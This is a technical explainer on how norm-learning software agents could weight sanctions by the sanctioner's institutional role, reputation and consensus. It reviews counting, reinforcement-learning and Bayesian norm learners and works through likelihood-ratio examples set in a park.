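# Weighting sanctioners by role, reputation and consensus when an agent learns norms

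## Learning norms from sanctions, and why it matters who sanctions

Norm learning is how an agent that enters a community works out what its members may do, must do and must not do. Newcomers rarely receive a complete list of rules, so they learn much of this from other people's reactions. When one person scolds another, for example, the newcomer recalls what the scolded person had just done and concludes that it was forbidden. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies groups of interacting programs, have built software agents that learn this way. Most of these agents count every scolding equally, whoever delivers it. Weighting sanctioners means letting some people's reactions change the learner's beliefs more than others'.

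Suppose a newcomer to a public park tries to learn its rules by watching people get scolded. A visitor shouts at a man who has just littered. A warden in uniform orders a woman off the grass. Later, a second visitor snaps at a teenager, and the newcomer cannot tell whether the teenager broke a rule or the two had quarrelled the day before. The newcomer has no reason to think these three scoldings are equally good evidence about the park's rules.

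### Norms, sanctions and punishments that answer no norm

A norm is a community's shared standard for what its members may, must or must not do, upheld by the reactions of others. More formally, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, define behaviour as normative when a conventional pattern of sanctioning with "generic" scope encourages it or discourages its opposite. A pattern is conventional when people reproduce it because of precedent, and its scope is generic when it holds across a large group of people who are mostly strangers to one another. A family's way of celebrating birthdays has narrow scope. So does one park visitor's habit of scolding everyone who plays a guitar, because other people do not reproduce it, even though it is regular.

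A sanction is an observable act of disapproval or penalty aimed at an agent for something it did or failed to do. It may affect other people more than it affects the target. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) treats sanctions largely as signals to everyone else, including people who hear of them only through gossip, who may then change how they would act in a situation they have never been in. Leibo and colleagues give the example of someone telling a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately. The prime minister never hears the remark, but the friend's idea of how a prime minister ought to behave may change. They also conjecture that newcomers to a population will adopt its existing norms, and they expect newcomers to do this by observing sanctions.

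Some punishments look like sanctions but enforce no shared norm. This report calls them non-normative punishment, and the usual cases are retaliation and the enforcement of a private preference. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, make a related distinction between mere punishment, which only penalizes the wrongdoer, and sanction, which also informs the wrongdoer and the public that the act violates a social norm. They report simulation work in which norms spread faster, and order took fewer resources to maintain, when enforcement also conveyed this information. An onlooker has more trouble than the punisher telling a sanction from mere punishment, because someone acting on a grudge can also say "you can't do that here". Andrighetto and colleagues list the motives of sanctioners among the questions that still need work. A sanctioner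 may act because its own welfare has fallen below some level, or because it wants others to behave in a certain way.

Onlookers seem to consider both explanations. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) compares several probabilistic models with human judgements in a scenario where one agent may litter and another may enforce a rule against it. Belief in the norm fell when the first agent littered and rose again when the second responded with enforcement. But enforcement raised both the estimated probability that a norm existed and the estimated probability that people had a personal desire consistent with it, so a single scolding does not distinguish between the two. Knowing roughly how often punishment appears when nobody has broken a norm (the false-punishment rate) would help, and that rate is unlikely to be the same for a warden, a stranger and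 a known troublemaker.

### Counting the acts that come before a sanction

*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, presents one of the earliest complete designs for a learner of this kind. The setting is also a park, though a simulated one, where agents can move, eat and litter. Each agent has two stores of norms. A personal norm, or p-norm, is a value the agent holds from past experience or preference, for instance that nobody should litter, and other agents may not share it. A group norm, or g-norm, is one the agent has inferred from its own interactions and from those it has observed between others.

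The two stores matter because an agent in this design may punish another for breaching the punisher's own p-norm, and an observer cannot tell that the sanction is personal. Savarimuthu and colleagues describe such a punisher as a norm entrepreneur, someone who proposes a norm to the rest. They suppose that the park starts with no norm against littering, only a few agents who dislike it. An observer who sees one of these agents yell at a litterer will treat the yell as evidence for a g-norm.

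The observer then runs the Prohibition Norm Identification algorithm. It begins with a log of events: agent A eats, A litters, A moves, B sanctions A. The log goes back a limited number of time steps, 20 in one experiment. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume that the observer can already recognise a yell or a disapproving shake of the head as a sanction, which they admit is a difficult problem.

Next, for each sanction in the log, the observer extracts the sanction and the last few acts before it. With a window of three acts, the log above yields the episode "eat, litter, move, sanction". The observer discards the rest of the log.

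The observer then calculates the share of episodes in which each act appears. (The paper's formal definition divides by the total number of recorded events, but its worked example uses shares of episodes.) Acts whose share reaches a chosen threshold become candidate norms. The observer combines these acts into ordered pairs, counts the pairs, keeps those that reach the threshold, and goes on to sequences of three. Sequences may repeat an act, because a community might tolerate littering once and punish it the second time.

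Savarimuthu and colleagues work through ten episodes of three acts each. Eating occurs in all ten, and so does littering. Moving occurs in four.

| Acts before the sanction | Share of the ten episodes | Kept at 25% | Kept at 50% | Kept at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eat | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| litter | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
| move | 40% | yes | no | no |
| eat, then litter | 100% | yes | yes | yes |
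| litter, then eat | 50% | yes | yes | no |
| eat, litter, eat | 30% | yes | no | no |
| litter, eat, litter | 20% | no | no | no |

Even the strictest threshold leaves both eating and littering on the list of candidate norms, because everyone who littered in these episodes had also eaten. The algorithm uses only the parts of the log that end in a sanction, so it doesn't count visitors who ate without being sanctioned, however many there were. The observer has to ask a nearby agent, in a separate step, whether a candidate really is a norm.

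The observer drops the sanctioner's name even earlier. The log records the name, in the entry "B sanctions A", and the observer uses it to work out which agents' events belong together. But once the observer has cut out the episode, it passes only the acts to the count. The published example does not identify who delivered the ten sanctions, and the algorithm would produce the same table whether ten visitors each scolded one litterer or one visitor delivered all ten sanctions as part of a private campaign.

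The algorithm gives every sanction one vote, so whoever sanctions most has the most influence. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that the warden scolds five people for littering, one irritable visitor scolds fifteen for playing music, and nobody in the log did both. Music then precedes 75% of the sanctions and littering 25%. At a threshold of 50%, the learner keeps music as a candidate prohibition and discards littering. If each sanctioner had one vote instead, each act would score 50% and both would remain candidates.

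Lowering the threshold can make matters worse. In one experiment, the agents start at 50% and lower the threshold by five percentage points whenever they find no norm, so they also consider acts that precede only a minority of sanctions. This helps them find rules that people enforce only occasionally, but it also makes them consider acts that merely irritate one person.

In the simulations, a few sanctioners were enough for other agents to infer norms. Only four of the 100 agents in the basic experiment punished littering, and no agent punished anything else, so all the evidence available to the other 96 came from those four and their personal norms. A further experiment spread 50 agents over four separate societies, with two punishers of littering and two punishers of eating who could move between them. The punishers of littering responded to 25% of the offences they objected to, and the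 punishers of eating to only 5%, but agents in the societies they visited still inferred norms against both. In one society the punisher of eating left at about step 440 and the punisher of littering at about step 463, and by step 560 no agent there held either norm. When a punisher of eating arrived at step 944, some agents began to infer the norm against eating again.

The experiment shows that agents can track change, but the change they track is in the presence of one or two individuals. Savarimuthu and colleagues assume throughout that a punisher has the social power to punish, and they leave richer roles and hierarchies of roles to future work. Their design gives a newcomer no way to treat an official enforcer differently from someone who punishes on a personal whim.

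### Learning from a public record of sanctions

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions in decentralized multi-agent settings*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) replaced the explicit count with neural networks. Their agents live in small video-game worlds and learn by reinforcement, which means trial and error in pursuit of reward. An agent can punish others nearby by firing a beam at them. It has a sanctioning opportunity whenever another agent is within range. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all these events, which Vinitsky and colleagues compare to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars might share.

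Each entry in the record has four parts (i, j, c, z): the sanctioner i, the target j, the context c, and the outcome z, which is 1 for disapproval and 0 for approval. The agent design, called the Classifier Norm Model, contains a classifier Ψ that takes in a context and puts out the probability that the group would disapprove. Training adjusts the classifier to minimise the loss

L = −(1/M) Σ [ z log Ψ(c) + (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)) ],

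where the sum runs over the M opportunities in the record. The loss is low when the classifier assigns a high probability to contexts in which someone fired and a low probability to contexts in which nobody did. The symbols i and j do not occur in it. The record holds the sanctioner's identity and the training signal leaves it out.

The classifier could, however, in principle learn that agents of a certain colour fire more readily. Its context is a picture of the scene from the sanctioner's own viewpoint, just before the decision to fire or not. The picture probably includes the sanctioner itself, and agents in these games change colour according to the work they have recently done. But colour does not show who the agent is, what office it holds or how accurate its past sanctions were. Vinitsky and colleagues trained the classifier on random samples of 32 disapprovals and 1,024 approvals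 at a time, without regard to who had fired, so a frequent sanctioner supplies more of the training data here too.

The agents also act on what they have learned. An agent gets a small bonus for punishing in a context where its classifier estimates the probability of disapproval to be at least one half. If the estimate is lower, punishing brings a penalty, which is twice the size of the bonus in the main experiments. Each learner therefore becomes a sanctioner, and its punishments go into the record the others learn from.

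Two games served as tests. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share a field of red, green and blue berries. Berries of a given colour grow faster when that colour fills more of the field, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Eight agents get two points for a red berry and one for any other, and the other eight get two for green and one for any other. In Clean Up with Startup Problem, apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on removing one of two types of pollution. In both games, agents have an incentive to eat rather than work. A first hit from the beam freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit within 50 steps takes ten points from it and removes it from play for a while.

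Groups with the classifier did better than groups of otherwise similar agents without it. Over 20 runs of the berry game, the dominant colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and the agents' combined reward rose. Ten runs of the cleaning game also ended with better coordination and higher reward. Agents with the classifier changed which acts they punished. Their gain did not come from punishing less, since the number of hits stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the cleaning game.

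Vinitsky and colleagues then used the cleaning game to test which parts of their design mattered. When the classifier kept learning throughout instead of stopping at a fixed point, combined reward rose sharply early on and then declined. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had witnessed itself, like the newcomer in the park, the group still beat the baseline but did worse than groups with the full public record. Making the bonus and penalty equal in size made a slight difference. They did not vary how much each sanctioner counted, so the experiments don't show whether weights would have helped.

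Agents in these games also fire the beam for selfish reasons, above all to get rid of a rival for a berry. This is non-normative punishment, but it is recorded as disapproval like every other use of the beam. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. They compare the beam to a car horn, which drivers use both to rebuke one another and to warn of danger, and then stipulate that all agents know which events count as sanctions. They also suggest that the classifier may at first learn a rule as simple as "fire at anyone who might compete with you for a visible berry". If so, a private interest that many agents happened to share was recorded as the group's disapproval, and the bonus then rewarded agents for enforcing it.

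### Grounds for a weight, and the question it answers

Three properties of a sanctioner could supply the information that both learners discard. The first is institutional role. A warden whom the park's rules empower to judge visitors may be more likely than a passer-by to punish for a breach of those rules. The second is reputation. A visitor whose past scoldings nearly always followed a real violation would count for more than one whose scoldings did not. The third is consensus. A scolding would gain weight if observers who had not taken their view from the scolder or from one another also judged the act to be wrong.

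The learner cannot turn any of these into a number until it has decided what it wants to know. It may want to know what is enforced in this place, meaning which acts will bring a penalty, or what the members endorse, meaning which rules they would support if asked. A sanction is relevant to both questions, but it can deserve a large weight for one and a small weight for the other.

Suppose the warden who ordered the woman off the grass simply likes a tidy lawn, and that no park rule forbids sitting there and no visitor minds. By the definitions above, the warden is enforcing a private preference, not a norm. A newcomer who wants to stay out of trouble should still take the warden very seriously, because the warden will be back tomorrow and can throw people out. But as evidence of how park-goers feel about sitting on the grass, the order is only one person's opinion, and the warden's official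 role gives it no extra weight unless the visitors chose the warden to speak for them.

The simulated park of Savarimuthu and colleagues deals almost entirely with enforcement. Its agents delete a norm when they stop seeing sanctions for it, but an absence of sanctions is poor evidence about whether the group endorses the norm. The paper notes that sanctions might stop because the punishers have left, or because everyone has accepted the norm so fully that nobody breaks it any more. In the second case, the agent deletes the norm when support for it is greatest, and will discover the mistake when somebody punishes it. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a similar problem as one possible reason why their classifier had to stop learning at a fixed point. Once punishment has suppressed an act, the record contains no new examples of it, and the network may lose what it had learned about the group's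 disapproval.

The opposite error, enforcement without endorsement, occurs in the berry game. In some runs the agents happened to plant a lot of blue early on and to punish those who did no planting. The classifiers learned the pattern, the bonus strengthened it, and the group settled on blue, a colour that none of the 16 agents prefers. A newcomer could watch every sanction in that field, find the sanctioners in close agreement, and correctly infer a norm in favour of blue. It would be wrong only if it also concluded that anyone there likes blue berries. Whether the agents endorse the norm in some other sense depends on what endorsement means. A field of one colour grows faster than a mixed field, so they may well be better off with blue than with no agreement, but they have no reason to choose blue over red or green.

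The formal definition from Leibo and colleagues falls on the enforcement side of this divide. It identifies a norm by a shared pattern of sanctioning, whether or not the people who sanction are glad of the rule. That is a sensible choice for a theory of how norms persist. Under this definition, the blue rule counts as a norm, but the warden's rule about the grass does not, because nobody else reproduces it. A learner that needs to know both what will be sanctioned and what people object to would have to keep two estimates for every act, each with its own set of weights. Neither the prohibition algorithm nor the Classifier Norm Model does so. For walking on the grass, such a learner would estimate a high probability of a scolding from the warden but have almost no evidence that any visitor objects.

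## Calculating how much one sanction should count

A sanction is strong evidence of a norm if people would rarely punish the act without one. If the park warden scolds almost nobody except people who break the rules, one scolding from the warden should do much to convince the newcomer that a rule exists. If an irritable visitor scolds nearly a third of the people who walk past, a scolding from that visitor should count for much less. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, quantifies this difference. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2016) used it to build a norm learner in *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. Their learner treats all sanctioners alike, but a small change to its formulas would let it distinguish between them.

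### The odds of a norm against no norm

The learner watches other agents travel through a graph, in which each point (node) is a state of the world and each link between nodes is an action, so a route is a sequence of actions. A norm restricts which routes agents may take. It may forbid a node altogether, require agents to reach it eventually, or apply only after an agent has passed some other node. The learner lists every norm of these kinds possible in the graph and treats each one as a hypothesis.

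For each candidate norm n, the learner keeps the odds of n against ∅, the hypothesis that there are no norms. Odds of 4 mean that n is four times as probable as ∅. After a new observation D, the learner calculates

new odds = old odds × P(D | n) / P(D | ∅).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the norm exists divided by its probability if the norm does not exist. The odds that the norm exists rise when the ratio is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. Successive ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a natural measure of a sanction's weight.

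Cranefield and colleagues use odds because candidate norms do not exclude one another. For example, if the only two ways from a to d lead through b and through c, a ban on b has the same effect as a duty to pass through c. The learner cannot divide 100% of its belief among overlapping hypotheses, so it compares each one with "no norm". Several candidates can therefore have high odds at once, including some that only resemble the real norm.

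### Signals and silences

When an agent breaks a norm, others may react with a visible signal such as a shout. Three probabilities describe how this happens:

- p_obs is the probability that someone observes a violation.
- p_sanc is the probability that an observed violation leads to a sanction.
- p_pun is the false-punishment rate, the probability that a punishment signal appears after any given step for reasons unrelated to a norm. Cranefield and colleagues mention malice and the sanctioner's personal values as possible reasons.

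Each probability has a single value for the whole population, and the learner cannot tell a sanction from a non-normative punishment by looking at it. At every step of a route, the learner checks whether the step would violate the candidate norm and whether a signal followed. The probabilities of the four possible results are:

| | Signal | Silence |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the candidate norm | p_pun + (1 − p_pun) × p_obs × p_sanc | (1 − p_pun) × (1 − p_obs × p_sanc) |
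| The step does not violate it | p_pun | 1 − p_pun |

The top left cell covers two ways for a signal to appear after a violation. Either a non-normative punishment occurs anyway, or it does not and somebody sees and sanctions the violation. If there are no norms, no step violates one, so the bottom row also gives the probabilities under ∅. Dividing the top row by the bottom row gives the likelihood ratios:

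signal after a violation: 1 + p_obs × p_sanc × (1 − p_pun) / p_pun

silence after a violation: 1 − p_obs × p_sanc.

In their experiments, Cranefield and colleagues set p_pun to 0.01 and both p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99. With these values, when a step violates the candidate norm, a signal multiplies the norm's odds by about 98 and silence multiplies them by about 0.02. A step that complies with the norm leaves the odds unchanged, whether or not a signal follows.

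These ratios can separate littering from eating, which the counting algorithm could not do. Suppose the Bayesian learner sees a visitor eat, hears nothing, then sees the visitor litter and hears a shout. If the odds of each norm start at 0.5, as in the experiments, the signal evidence raises the odds of a norm against littering to 49 and lowers the odds of a norm against eating to 0.01. This works only because the learner assumes that a sanction comes immediately after the violation. If a shout could come a few steps late, it might have been about the eating. Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that delayed sanctions would need a more complex formula.

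The learner also treats the routes agents take as evidence. It assumes that a share of agents, p_comp, choose only among routes that comply with the norm, while the rest choose among all routes. A route that breaks a candidate norm multiplies that norm's odds by 1 − p_comp, because only the second group would take such a route if the norm existed.

The violation itself lowers the odds that a norm exists, which can cancel most of the effect of the sanction that follows. If the learner expects 99% of agents to comply, the violation multiplies the odds by 0.01 and the sanction multiplies them by 98, leaving them almost unchanged. If it expects only 70% to comply, the violation multiplies the odds by 0.3, and the two together raise them about 29-fold. The paper doesn't give these products, but they follow from its formulas. A punished violation is much stronger evidence of a norm in a community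 where people often break rules.

### Tests on simulated travellers

Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a random graph with 35 nodes and repeated each experiment 50 times. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, add that the graph was a tree and allowed 1,932 candidate norms, of which seven were real. A simulated traveller who knew the seven norms produced the routes. The learner watched the routes, ranked the candidates by their odds, and adopted a fixed number from the top.

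Two differently worded norms can restrict routes in the same way, so Cranefield and colleagues scored the learner on its behaviour. When the learner follows the norms it has inferred, precision is the share of its routes that comply with the real norms. Recall is the share of all compliant routes that the learner allows itself. An agent that follows too many nonexistent norms has low recall because it avoids acceptable routes.

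They compared the learner with two earlier methods. The data-mining method is the counting approach of Savarimuthu and colleagues. The plan-recognition method infers norms from the states that agents always reach or always avoid. After 20 observations, the average scores were:

| Probability of violation | Bayesian learner: precision / recall | Data mining: precision / recall | Plan recognition: precision / recall |
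|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Cranefield and colleagues say the older methods scored low because they infer many more norms and so rule out nearly everything. That explanation fits plan recognition, which inferred about 25 norms at the 30% setting, but not data mining, which inferred about 16 when the Bayesian learner inferred about 18. Data mining seems to have inferred the wrong norms rather than too many.

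Part of the gap also comes from how the test was set up. Cranefield and colleagues warn that the methods can express different kinds of norm and that the real norms were written in the language of their own learner. They still consider the comparison valid because it scores behaviour, not the wording of norms. But the simulated travellers also chose their routes by the procedure that the learner's formulas assume, an advantage no learner would have in a real park.

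To measure what sanctions contributed, Cranefield and colleagues ran the learner with and without the signals. When violations were rare, precision started at around 60% with signals and 55% without. When 30% of behaviour was non-compliant, the signals made a larger difference, raising precision and lowering recall. They suggest that recall fell because non-normative punishments led the learner to avoid some acceptable routes.

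However, the paper's conclusion states that sanctions substantially improve recall. Cranefield, Savarimuthu and colleagues (2015) had made the same claim about preliminary experiments in a two-page abstract also called *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification*. The gain in precision is therefore the safer finding. If the explanation for the lower recall is right, even a false-punishment rate of 1% led the learner to infer some rules that did not exist.

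### A false-punishment rate for each sanctioner

Later Bayesian learners have mostly developed other parts of the design. Cranefield and Dhiman removed the need to list every candidate norm in advance, and in their main test, with a simulated robot arm, the learner's only evidence is the robot's behaviour. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, applied the same odds against "no norm" to 513,906 sequences of events between pairs of governments, extracted from a database of news reports. They looked for norms that bind all countries alike and dropped the countries' names when training their model of ordinary behaviour. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes sanctions as evidence that a norm exists but leaves them out of its experiments.

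None of these learners gives each sanctioner a separate p_pun. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that trust scores could supply information about sanctioners, but did not build or test this. The calculations below extend their formulas and are also untested.

Suppose the warden has a false-punishment rate of 0.01, the irritable visitor has a rate of 0.30, and p_obs and p_sanc are 0.99 for both. A scolding from the warden multiplies the odds by 98, while one from the visitor multiplies them by about 3.3 (1 + 0.98 × 0.70 / 0.30). The natural logarithms of these ratios are 4.59 and 1.19, so roughly four scoldings from the visitor count as much as one from the warden.

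The ratio is very sensitive to errors in small rates. If the warden's true rate is 0.02 instead of 0.01, the ratio falls from 98 to 49, and if it is 0.001, the ratio rises to 980. For the visitor, a true rate of 0.29 instead of 0.30 only raises the ratio from 3.3 to 3.4. The learner therefore needs its most accurate estimates for the sanctioners it trusts most, but their rates are also the hardest to estimate because they rarely make mistakes.

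Summing the four scoldings also assumes that the visitor's unjustified scoldings are random. They may be if the visitor is bad-tempered, but not if the visitor hates music and scolds every guitarist. If the learner treats such a visitor as randomly irritable, with a rate of 0.30, fifteen scoldings for playing music multiply the odds of a norm against music by more than 50 million. Giving each scolding a low weight does not protect the learner if the same private motive causes them all.

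A better model would include the private motive as a separate explanation. Suppose the learner believes that, if there is no shared norm, there is a 30% chance that the visitor has a personal rule against music and enforces it as reliably as a shared one. The odds of a shared norm can then rise by a factor of at most 1/0.30, or about 3.3, however many times the visitor scolds a guitarist. The first scolding produces nearly all of that increase. To learn more, the learner has to see how other people react to the guitar.

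Human observers seem to make some allowance for a sanctioner's own desires. The models in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* treat both the norm and the desires of the person who may enforce it as causes of enforcement. In the littering scenario, the best of these models correlated at 0.93 with participants' beliefs about norms and desires. A version with norms alone reached 0.46, though it was bound to do badly on the questions about desires.

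Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, tested more directly how a sanctioner's motives affect what people learn. They gave 358 participants stories about invented societies in which an authority catches someone performing an unfamiliar act, such as "daxing", and punishes the person harshly, mildly or not at all. When the story described the authority as caring about justice, punishment raised participants' ratings of how wrong the act was by an estimated 1.28 points on a seven-point scale, compared with no punishment. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the effect was 0.59 points smaller, or about half as large.

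### What silence shows

In the Bayesian model, a failure to punish an act when someone could have done so can count almost as much as a sanction. Under the settings of Cranefield and colleagues, each unpunished violation multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 0.02, which nearly cancels the effect of one sanction.

A reading this strong is justified only if the sanctioner nearly always acts. The travelling punishers in the simulated park were far more selective. The next table shows how the two ratios change at rates like theirs (one violation in four or one in twenty). All values assume that the sanctioner sees 99% of violations.

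| Sanctioner | p_pun | p_sanc | A sanction multiplies the odds by | A silence multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, nearly always acts | 0.01 | 0.99 | 98 | 0.02 |
| Careful, acts on one violation in four | 0.01 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75 |
| Careful, acts on one violation in twenty | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| Irritable, nearly always acts | 0.30 | 0.99 | 3.3 | 0.02 |
| Irritable, acts on one violation in four | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.75 |

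Suppose a careful warden sees four people walk on the grass and scolds one of them. Two learners watch this and update their odds that walking on the grass is forbidden. The first knows that the warden acts on one violation in four, so it multiplies the odds by 25 once, for the scolding, and by 0.75 three times, for the people who weren't scolded. Its odds end up about 11 times as high as before. The second expects the warden to act nearly every time, so it multiplies by 98 once and by 0.02 three times. Its odds fall by a factor of about 1,300, and it becomes almost certain that walking on the grass is allowed.

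The false-punishment rate does not appear in the ratio for silence. Scolding from the irritable visitor who nearly always acts is weak evidence of a violation, but silence from the same visitor is strong evidence that there was none, because they would almost certainly have complained about a real one. Radkani and colleagues found something similar in a second study, with 535 participants. Observers learned more about an act's wrongness when an ally of the target punished it, or when a competitor of the target let it pass. The effect was clear when participants knew nothing else about the authority's motives or the act, but only marginal when the story said that the authority cared about justice.

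Distrust of an authority, however, seems to weaken the evidence from both punishment and silence. In an earlier study with 100 participants, also called *What people learn from punishment*, Radkani and Saxe (2023) found that the more legitimate people thought an authority was, the more they changed their view of the act, judging it worse after harsh punishment and less wrong after no punishment. Raising p_pun alone would not reproduce this, since it leaves the ratio for silence unchanged. The learner would also have to lower p_sanc, which means assuming that an authority indifferent to justice reacts less to whether anyone has broken a rule.

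Researchers who train software agents through human feedback have met the same problem. The 2021 survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* reports that some trainers mainly reward correct actions, some mainly punish wrong ones and others give hardly any feedback. It also describes an experiment in which the instructions to trainers changed what their silence meant, so the agent had to interpret silence differently to perform well. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* presents two algorithms that interpret feedback according to each trainer's strategy. These trainers were teaching tasks, not enforcing norms, but a norm learner could estimate a sanctioner's habits in the same way.

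The learner would also need to know who was watching. If the warden was turned away, p_obs is zero and the silence leaves the odds unchanged. If three visitors watch in silence, the learner can multiply their three ratios only if each decided independently whether to speak. People who leave enforcement to the warden may say nothing about an act they all think is wrong.

### When a trust score is good enough

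A simpler method is to give each sanctioner a trust score between 0 and 1, then add that score to an act's total each time the sanctioner punishes it. This ranks candidate norms in the same order as the Bayesian calculation if the scores are proportional to the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, the errors are independent, and the record contains no informative silences or other evidence. It may also be good enough when the sanctioners are about equally reliable and the learner only needs to rank acts that people punish often.

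The scores people would naturally choose are not proportional to those logarithms. If the learner scores each sanctioner as 1 minus the false-punishment rate, the warden gets 0.99 and the irritable visitor gets 0.70. Ten scoldings from the visitor then total 7.0, slightly more than the 6.93 total for seven from the warden. With the logarithms as weights, and with random errors, the visitor's ten total 11.9 and the warden's seven total 32.1.

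Low trust scores also cause errors. If a visitor punishes only for private reasons and never reacts to a breach of a shared norm, the visitor's likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A hundred scoldings should therefore leave the odds unchanged, but with a trust score of 0.1 they would count as much as ten from a perfectly trusted sanctioner. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the score is no better. A ratio of 3.3 and a score of 0.2 give 0.66, which would turn weak evidence for the norm into evidence against it.

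Scoring people by the share of their past sanctions that were justified has a less obvious fault, which is that the share depends on how often other people misbehave. Take the warden with a false-punishment rate of 0.01 per step. If 30% of the steps the warden watches are violations, about 98% of the warden's sanctions are justified. If only 1% are violations, about half are justified, because nearly every step is innocent and gives the warden a chance to punish by mistake. Each of the warden's sanctions multiplies the odds by 98 in both cases, but a learner that used the share as a trust score would halve the warden's weight just because people in the park misbehaved less often.

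## Setting a weight from the sanctioner's institutional role

An institutional role is a position, such as warden or moderator, that carries authority under the community's rules to judge or sanction. A learner can use a sanctioner's role to set a first weight, then revise it once the individual's record is known. On a first morning in the park, for example, the newcomer has no record of past scoldings from which to estimate each person's false-punishment rate, but can see who is wearing a warden's uniform. If the newcomer believes that wardens rarely scold people who have done nothing wrong, a scolding from anyone in that uniform can start with a likelihood ratio near 98, and one from an irritable stranger with a ratio near 3.3.

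### When an act counts as an official sanction

A registrar can marry a couple by pronouncing them married, which a wedding guest can't do by saying the same words. Jones and Sergot (1996), in *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, represent this difference with the relation A ⇒s B, which means that A counts as B under the rules of institution s. An agent has institutional power when the rules make its acts count as something that the same acts by others would not.

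A longer notation sets out what a learner would have to know:

power(i, s, cond, proc, n) = (cond ∧ done(i, proc)) ⇒s n.

If the conditions cond hold and agent i carries out the procedure proc, then n becomes an official fact in institution s. In the park, i is the warden and s is the set of bylaws. The conditions are that the warden is on duty and inside the gates, the procedure is to write out a penalty notice, and n is that the visitor owes a fine. If another visitor wrote an identical notice, nobody would owe a fine. That visitor's disapproval may still be a sanction in the everyday sense, but not an official sanction.

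Someone can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. Jones and Sergot use an example from the philosopher David Makinson, in which a church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless the couple promise to raise their children in the faith. A priest who ignores this may face a reprimand, but the marriage is still valid. Similarly, a warden can issue a valid fine that the bylaws did not justify. The newcomer can therefore infer from the warden's institutional power that the fine will have consequences, but not how often such fines follow real violations, which is the frequency the likelihood ratio depends on.

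### Role, jurisdiction and proof

To use roles in the Bayesian calculation, the learner could store each role's false-punishment rate and jurisdiction, along with the probability that the sanctioner holds the role. Nobody has tested this design, and the figures below are worked examples based on the formulas of Cranefield and colleagues.

The jurisdiction lists the places, times and acts that the role covers. When a warden scolds someone for walking on the grass, the learner uses the warden's rate of 0.01. When the same warden complains about a visitor's clothes, or scolds a stranger at the bus stop outside, the learner uses the rate for an ordinary visitor. The learner should also interpret silence according to role, because responding to violations is part of a warden's job but not a visitor's.

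Proof is harder, because an official fact such as "this person is a warden" is an entry in the institution's records and not something a newcomer can see. The newcomer sees a jacket. Suppose that a person in a warden's jacket is either a real warden with a false-punishment rate of 0.01 or an irritable visitor in a borrowed jacket with a rate of 0.30. Both respond to nearly all violations. The learner has to average the probabilities of a scolding with and without the norm, and only then divide:

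| Probability that the warden is genuine | One scolding multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98 |
| 99% | 76 |
| 95% | 40 |
| 90% | 25 |
| 50% | 6.3 |

A 5% chance that the warden is an impostor cuts the likelihood ratio by more than half. A learner that instead averaged the two likelihood ratios would get 89 when the warden is 90% likely to be real, which is more than three times the correct value. Averaging gives the wrong answer because real wardens rarely scold people without justification, so if there is no norm, a scolding from someone in the jacket most probably comes from an impostor.

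More scoldings from the same person do not remove the doubt about whether the warden is genuine. If the chance of that is 90%, two scoldings for the same act multiply the odds by about 106 rather than 625 (25 × 25), because an impostor would have given both. The newcomer would learn more by asking at the park office.

### A norm recogniser that records the source

EMIL-A is an agent architecture from a European research project on how norms emerge. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes its norm recogniser, the module that decides whether something the agent has seen or heard reveals a norm. Each input has a source, an action, a type and an observer. The type may be a behaviour, a plain assertion, a request, a statement that someone may, must or must not do something, or a judgement that an act is right or wrong.

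If somebody tells an EMIL-A agent that people must keep off the grass, the agent stores this "must" directly in the second layer of its working memory as a candidate norm. It then pays closer attention to the subject and stores related behaviour, assertions and requests in the first layer. Once the share of people it sees complying passes a threshold, the candidate becomes a belief and moves to long-term memory, which ranks norms by salience, meaning how active they appear to be in the group. Cecconi and colleagues give no figure for the threshold. If nothing more happens for a fixed time, the agent drops the candidate.

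The recogniser records the source but doesn't check its authority, so a "must" from the warden creates the same candidate as one from the irritable visitor. The omission is partly a matter of principle. Cecconi and colleagues distinguish laws, which institutions issue and enforce with defined penalties, from social norms, which people enforce on one another less predictably. However, they argue that agents need the same mental equipment to recognise both.

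The compliance threshold partly substitutes for a check on authority. If the irritable visitor announces that nobody may play music and everyone carries on playing, the agent never adopts the candidate norm as a belief. But compliance can mislead the agent. Visitors may keep off the grass because it is muddy, and the agent would count them as supporters of the rule. The threshold also excludes norms that people often break, although a punished violation is stronger evidence in communities where violations are common.

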